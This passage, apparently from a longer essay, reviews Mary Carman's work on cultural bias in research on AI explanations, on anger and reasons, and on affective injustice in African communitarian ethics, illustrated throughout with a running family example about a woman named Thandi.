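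Dividing the world into individualist and collectivist cultures is also crude. Lavelle thinks the labels track general trends but are too broad to produce testable predictions. For example, Chinese and Iranian families both value harmony at home, but Chinese parents typically discipline a disobedient child firmly, while Iranian mothers often stay silent and ignore the misbehaviour. Barrett and Saxe (2021), writing about moral judgement, think it is more accurate to study how much people consider others' minds in different contexts than to rank whole cultures, because some of these patterns are the same across cultures. Similarly, people might want one kind of AI explanation for a cancer diagnosis and another for a film recommendation, wherever they live.

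Peters and Carman accept much of this. They say the labels risk stereotyping people, and researchers might do better to drop them and ask who is satisfied with which explanation, and when. They used country or region as a stand-in for culture because the papers rarely reported anything else, and they acknowledge that this ignores expatriates and mixed populations, such as people in a Chicago sample who grew up in Mumbai. They also warn that they may have missed research in other languages, and that the boom in Chinese AI research may counteract some of the bias they found.

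The evidence is thinnest for Africa. Carman and Peters describe studies of how people explain behaviour in places such as India, China, Korea and Saudi Arabia. Their table of the psychological research most relevant to XAI names no African country, and they report no finding about how Africans explain behaviour. But in The Conversation, they say that internalist explanations are "not obviously preferred" in collectivist societies, "such as those commonly found across Africa or south Asia".

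This is cautiously worded and may well be true. But to reach this conclusion they have to apply results from Asia to Africa on the grounds that societies in both places are collectivist, which is uncomfortably close to what they criticise in other researchers. African communitarian philosophy can't supply the missing evidence either, because a philosopher can hold that community comes first without knowing how a nurse in Lagos explains why a colleague was late.

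### Newer studies

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) supports the general worry about broad claims. It describes a survey and an experiment on several kinds of explanation, including complete explanations, selective ones that leave some factors out, and contrastive ones that explain why one thing happened rather than another. The participants generally preferred complete explanations, and favoured selective ones mainly in less professional contexts, although XAI researchers have often assumed that selective and contrastive explanations suit people best.

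Peters and Carman's examples of unrestricted conclusions in literature reviews include the computer scientist Tim Miller's 2019 claim that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. The newer result doesn't refute him, because it concerns what people prefer rather than what they expect. But a developer who had treated his claim as a rule would have given many of the newer study's participants explanations they liked less. That study wasn't cross-cultural, but it suggests that context and individual differences can undermine a broad claim even before cultural differences are considered.

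*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) compares 829 participants from the United States, Germany, Australia and China. Each imagined a medical, financial or educational situation and made eleven choices between two AI systems with different traits. This works better than asking people what they value, because nearly everyone will say they value everything, while a choice makes them give something up. But the experiment was about ethical principles for AI and did not compare internalist explanations with externalist ones. Three of the four countries are also WEIRD, and none is African.

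A similar experiment could test Peters and Carman's hypothesis directly. Researchers could show both versions of the flu explanation to patients in Johannesburg, Delhi and Chicago and ask which they would prefer from a clinic. The material would cost little, since a chatbot can write the same explanation in either style.

However, the researchers would have to choose the wording carefully. One pair of explanations in the 2024 paper is for a learning program called Wiski. In the internalist version, Wiski "thinks" that an exercise matches the pupil's level. In the externalist version, the exercise matched the level of most users like her, which is evidence that the internalist version leaves out. If pupils in Delhi preferred the externalist version, it might be because they like having a reason, which pupils in Chicago might like as well.

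## Emotion, reason and anger in Carman's philosophy

Carman's main question about emotion is how someone acting from emotion can also be acting for a reason. Suppose Thandi gives her brother money for their mother's medicine, and he bets it on a football match. When she finds out, she drives to his house and shouts at him in anger.

Some explanations of an action don't give the person's reasons for it. If Thandi shouted because she had slept only three hours, her tiredness would help explain the shouting, but she wouldn't see it as a reason to shout. Anyone who thinks people can act rationally out of anger has to explain how anger differs from tiredness in this respect.

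### Emotions as a way of tracking reasons

The usual answer starts from the fact that emotions are about something. Thandi is angry at her brother for betting the money, and in her anger she sees him as having wronged their mother. Philosophers call this the emotion's intentional content. Döring, in *Seeing What to Do*, compares it to the content of sense perception. Someone who sees rain through the window doesn't have to infer that it is raining, and the belief that it is raining can justify taking an umbrella. Döring thinks an emotion can likewise justify a judgement without inference, and the judgement can justify an action. On this view emotions track reasons. What Thandi's brother did with the money is her reason for confronting him, and she notices that reason through her anger.

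But a calm accountant could notice it too. If the content supplies the reason, the hot, unpleasant feeling of anger seems only to motivate Thandi to act. Carman addresses this problem in a 2018 paper, "How Emotions do not Provide Reasons to Act", whose abstract is on PhilPeople. She discusses the philosopher Patricia Greenspan's view that the discomfort of an emotion like anger can reinforce reasons a person already has. On this view, the discomfort of staying angry would strengthen Thandi's existing reason to confront her brother.

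As her title suggests, Carman disagrees. One difficulty is that Thandi could also relieve the discomfort by going for a run or drinking half a bottle of wine. If relief gives her a reason to act, it gives her just as much reason to drink the wine. That reason is also about Thandi, whereas her anger is about her brother and her mother. Greenspan could reply that this sort of anger comes back until somebody deals with its cause. That is often true, but sometimes a run is enough to end the anger.

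### Caring and feeling

Carman's own proposal is about caring. In *Emotionally guiding our actions*, Carman (2017) describes the challenge as showing how people can guide their actions by emotional considerations that they see as reasons. Thandi, for example, has to be able to treat what her brother did as counting in favour of confronting him. It isn't enough that her anger happens to coincide with a good reason.

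Carman argues that Thandi can, because someone who has emotions cares about things. Since Thandi cares about her mother, she can be aware of the lost money as a *pro tanto* reason to confront her brother, meaning a reason that has some weight but could be outweighed. If the pharmacy closes in ten minutes, for example, she has a better reason to buy the medicine first. She can even come to see the lost money as the reason for which she should act. Thandi can therefore be furious and still weigh one reason against another, which would be hard to explain if anger only pushed her to act.

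This works well for Thandi, but her brother cares about winning, and in his excitement before the match he saw the bet as worth making. Caring seems to explain how someone can treat a consideration as a reason, while leaving open whether it is a good one. Hatred is a harder case of the same kind. In the PhilPeople abstract of her 2022 chapter on hatred, Carman cites research on which hatred appears to aim to destroy its target, not merely to hurt it. A person could pursue that goal with great care and patience.

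In a 2023 paper, Carman returns to the tracking view with a broader criticism. She starts from how people experience their emotions, and from a growing consensus that emotions involve intentional feelings, feelings that are themselves about something. On this account, Thandi's feeling of outrage at her brother is how the wrong appears to her, rather than a judgement about him accompanied by a separate sensation such as a tight chest. Carman argues that, if this is right, the tracking view explains at best part of how emotions contribute to action.

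A smoke alarm tracks smoke without caring whether the house burns down. Thandi cares whether her mother gets her medicine, so describing her anger only as a detector of wrongs leaves something out. Döring would probably agree, since she holds that anyone who sees things rightly must also have a motive to act accordingly. The remaining disagreement is whether the feeling adds anything beyond the content and the motive. If Thandi took a strong sedative, she might still recognise that her brother did wrong and still drive to his house, but feel nothing. People who think she would have lost only a sensation will prefer the tracking view, while those who think she would have lost part of her grasp of why it matters will prefer Carman's.

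### Frustration and anger

Carman thinks philosophers have neglected frustration, although it is central to many cases of moral anger in politics. In a 2020 paper, she analyses frustration mainly through then-recent student protests in South Africa, and argues that the movement between frustration and moral anger is important in its own right.

In ordinary speech, people are frustrated when something blocks what they are trying to do, and it needn't be anyone's fault. Moral anger adds the thought that somebody has done wrong. Thandi will be frustrated if the clinic runs out of her mother's pills three weeks in a row, and angry if she then learns that the manager has been selling them. Students who can't pay their fees might also go from frustration to anger when they conclude that somebody could have prevented the problem. A lot of political argument is about whether that step is justified.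 For example, an official who says he understands the students' frustration is responding to their difficulty without accepting that he wronged them.

If anger involves a claim that somebody has done wrong, it can also lead people to find out more. The blog post *The rational value of political anger* (Carman, 2017) opens with a quotation from the poet and activist Audre Lorde: "When we turn from anger we turn from insight". A later paper, *Unpacking a Charge of Emotional Irrationality* (Carman, 2022), considers how anger can help people come to know and understand the issue they are angry about, but also how its nature may undermine that process.

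Both could happen to Thandi. Because she is angry, she goes through the old pharmacy receipts and finds that her brother did the same thing in March. A calmer sister might have let it go and never known. But Thandi may also be too angry to listen when he says he has already arranged to pay the pharmacy on Friday.

People often call an angry person irrational. Carman thinks they are tacitly assuming that anger undermines the person's capacity to engage rationally. Whether the person can engage rationally is a separate question from whether they are right. Thandi may be right about her brother and bad at listening to him, or the other way round. Someone who calls her irrational has usually judged whether she has a case by how loud she is. It would be fairer to ask whether she would change her mind if her brother showed her a message from the pharmacy, since many angry people would and some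 calm people wouldn't.

### Harmony and justified anger

Thandi's relatives might agree that her brother behaved badly and, without calling her irrational, ask her to drop the matter for the sake of peace in the family. An African communitarian ethic that makes harmony the central good seems to support them, particularly Desmond Tutu's version, which treats anger and resentment as things to avoid.

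Carman explains in her 2024 paper that this is a problem because, if harmony is the only ultimate goal, disruption has a place only when it leads to harmony later. Thandi would then have to show that shouting at her brother will eventually bring the family closer. But anger may have value even when it achieves nothing. Philosophers call anger *apt* if it represents things accurately, for instance by responding to a genuine injustice. Telling someone to moderate apt anger because it is unproductive can amount to asking her to accept the injustice.

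Carman and others call this an affective injustice, a wrong done to people in their emotional lives. She uses the philosopher Francisco Gallegos's definition of it as depriving people, in a morally objectionable way, of emotional goods that others owe them. Aptness is one such good. She argues that under apartheid, an ethic of this kind would have made victims choose between getting angry about real injustices and acting morally.

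The University of KwaZulu-Natal philosopher Bernard Matolino had asked the prior question of what part emotion plays in communitarian ethics. His *Emotion as a Feature of Aristotelian Eudaimonia and African Communitarianism* (2015) compares that ethics with Aristotle's, then discusses Léopold Senghor, who thought that Africans know things by feeling at one with them, while Europeans stand back and analyse. Matolino objects that Africans have other ways of knowing too, and that a whole race can't know things in the same way. He also thinks an ethic based on feeling for one's kin suits small, close-knit communities and may fail in a city of strangers.

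Matolino therefore wants a justification for emotion that doesn't come from emotion itself. He also uses the example of a brother. Loving one's brother is natural and hardly needs explaining. But if a woman has reasons not to love her brother, and still finds herself obliged to love him for some reason beyond natural affection, Matolino says her love rests on reason. For communitarians, that reason would be the need to sustain the community, because people depend on it to work out what they value.

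By this standard Thandi has a reason to go on loving her brother, but it is less clear whether she has a reason to be angry with him. Carman took up that question in a 2022 paper on Matolino's view. She borrows the idea of *reactive attitudes* from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. These are emotions, such as resentment, that respond to the attitudes people express through their actions. She argues that disruptive emotions can help a community by revealing problems and moving people to address them, and that they partly make up the relationships that form a community. If Thandi could calmly watch her brother gamble away the medicine money, she would hardly be treating him as a brother.

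The second argument is more useful against the relatives because it doesn't depend on how the quarrel turns out. But it supports only a readiness to get angry, and sets no limit on how angry Thandi may be or for how long. Siblings who haven't spoken for thirty years also have a relationship, though it consists mostly of resentment. Matolino's account might supply a limit, since he draws on Aristotle, who thought people could feel too much anger or too little.

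### Metz's theory

The theory of Thaddeus Metz, of the University of Pretoria, seemed to offer Carman a better solution because it asks people to respect each individual's capacity for harmonious relationship rather than maximise harmony itself. Carman argued in a 2023 paper that this leaves room for anger, since respecting someone's capacity partly means responding to how he uses it. Thandi's brother was able to care about their mother's health but didn't, and by getting angry Thandi takes that ability seriously. Her anger may also be a way to stand in solidarity with her mother. If the relatives tell her to suppress it, they are asking her to give up part of what a harmonious relationship involves.

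A year later Carman withdrew this defence. She still thinks Metz's theory can accommodate Thandi's anger, but only because it puts the individual's capacity first. She now thinks this stops the theory from being communitarian.

Metz says a property is relational if it makes essential reference to something beyond the individual. Carman replies that a person might exercise this capacity on herself, by identifying with some parts of herself and not others. She mentions Beatriz Flamini, who spent five hundred days alone in a cave and reported that her conversations with herself were getting friendlier. She adds that if the capacity counts as relational just because a full description of it mentions other people, then so does the capacity for language, and it is unclear what "relational" distinguishes.

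Metz had answered a similar objection in 2014 by saying that he was only identifying what is morally valuable about a person, and wasn't claiming that anyone could live, or have this capacity, without support from others. Carman accepts that but thinks it misses the point, because Metz still ranks the individual who has the capacity above the harmonious community.

The cave is not a very good example, because Flamini had a lifetime of practice with other people before she went in and recorded videos for researchers while she was there. The objection about ranking doesn't depend on her case, though, and it seems to describe Metz's theory correctly. But it is an odd reason for someone in Thandi's position to reject the theory, because the ranking protects her. If actual harmony came first, she would find it hard to refuse her relatives.

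Carman sees this difficulty and considers whether the fault lies with the idea of affective injustice. If harmony is the ultimate value, it may sometimes be right to deny people their anger, and then they suffer no injustice. Carman worries that concluding instead that communitarianism must be wrong, as many readers would, is "an easy way out". She quotes the philosopher Jonathan Chimakonam, who traces the growth of African philosophy in the twentieth century to *ọnụma*, or frustration, at colonialism, racialism and the legacies of slavery. It would be strange to defend the emotions of oppressed people by dismissing an ethic that some of them developed out of frustration with their oppressors.

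She leaves the choice open. One possibility is to treat harmony as a virtue for people to cultivate instead of a goal to maximise. Another is to rethink affective injustice, with help from African feminists, some of whom criticise communitarianism. The feminists seem especially relevant because the tradition of a people oppressed by colonisers can still place greater demands on daughters than on sons, as in Thandi's family, where peace and quiet would mainly benefit her brother.

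### Metz's reply

Metz (2025), in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, replies to Carman's 2023 paper but doesn't mention that she has since changed her mind. He says she is "dead right" that anger can be part of respecting someone's capacity for relationship. But he thinks anger belongs mainly to the theory of good character, whereas his book was about right action.

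His example is a peacekeeper who shoots attackers to stop them from killing a woman for her ethnicity. The peacekeeper acts permissibly whether or not he is angry with them. If he is angry, and the anger is part of why he shoots, he shows no bad character and may be a better person for it.

Metz also accepts Carman's point that his theory needs to cover structural injustice, where no particular person seems guilty. If the clinic keeps running out of pills because of how the health system allocates money, Thandi may have nobody to blame. Metz welcomes Carman's suggestion that an institution can be treated as something like an agent. It has no natural capacity for relationships, but the people in it do, and their choices produce the principles it acts on.

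However, his answer about character doesn't fully address affective injustice. Even if Thandi's anger is admirable, it doesn't follow that her relatives wrong her by telling her to stop. To show that they do, Metz would need a duty to leave room for other people's anger. He could perhaps derive one from his theory, since telling someone to be quiet is an action and can be disrespectful, but he doesn't argue for it in the reply.

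Another part of Metz's reply bears on Carman's 2024 objection. The philosopher Edwin Etieyibo accuses Metz of cultural imperialism for making African morality "less African". Metz answers that every long-standing tradition has some insight into morality and some gaps that other traditions might fill. For example, he says African philosophers have apparently approved of giving men and women different opportunities in education and work, and he thinks a moral theory shouldn't copy this. He would presumably tell Carman that a theory can learn from communitarianism without keeping all of it. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but in making it he would concede much of what she says about the theory's origins.

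### Damping emotions directly

The philosopher Thomas Douglas has proposed improving people morally by directly modulating "counter-moral" emotions, roughly those that get in the way of acting well. Carman responds in a 2021 paper. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, she assumes for the sake of argument that moral enhancement is permissible, but objects that direct modulation fails to address underlying aspects of a person's psychology, which will go on producing such emotions.

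Suppose Thandi's brother gambled the money partly out of resentment, because he believes the family has always favoured his sister. A drug might dull the resentment for an evening, but he would still believe that she was the favourite, and next month that belief might make him jealous or contemptuous instead. This fits Carman's earlier view that emotions are closely connected to what people care about. If he cares a great deal about his place in the family, a drug that acts only on the resentment would not change that.

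Her objection is weaker if the drug is only part of the treatment. A few calm weeks might let the brother talk to his sister and find out that he was wrong. Some outbursts may also have a mainly physical cause, such as a side effect of another medicine, in which case there may be little else to address.

Metz also has doubts about moral enhancement, but for a different reason. He argues that people enhanced by someone else would deserve much less credit for acting well, and he says he wouldn't want a spouse who stayed with him because of drugs. His objection would hold even if the treatment worked perfectly, whereas Carman objects that damping an emotion won't work well enough.

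Anyone using such a drug would also have to decide which emotions are counter-moral. Thandi's relatives might well give it to her instead of her brother because they want a quiet family dinner.
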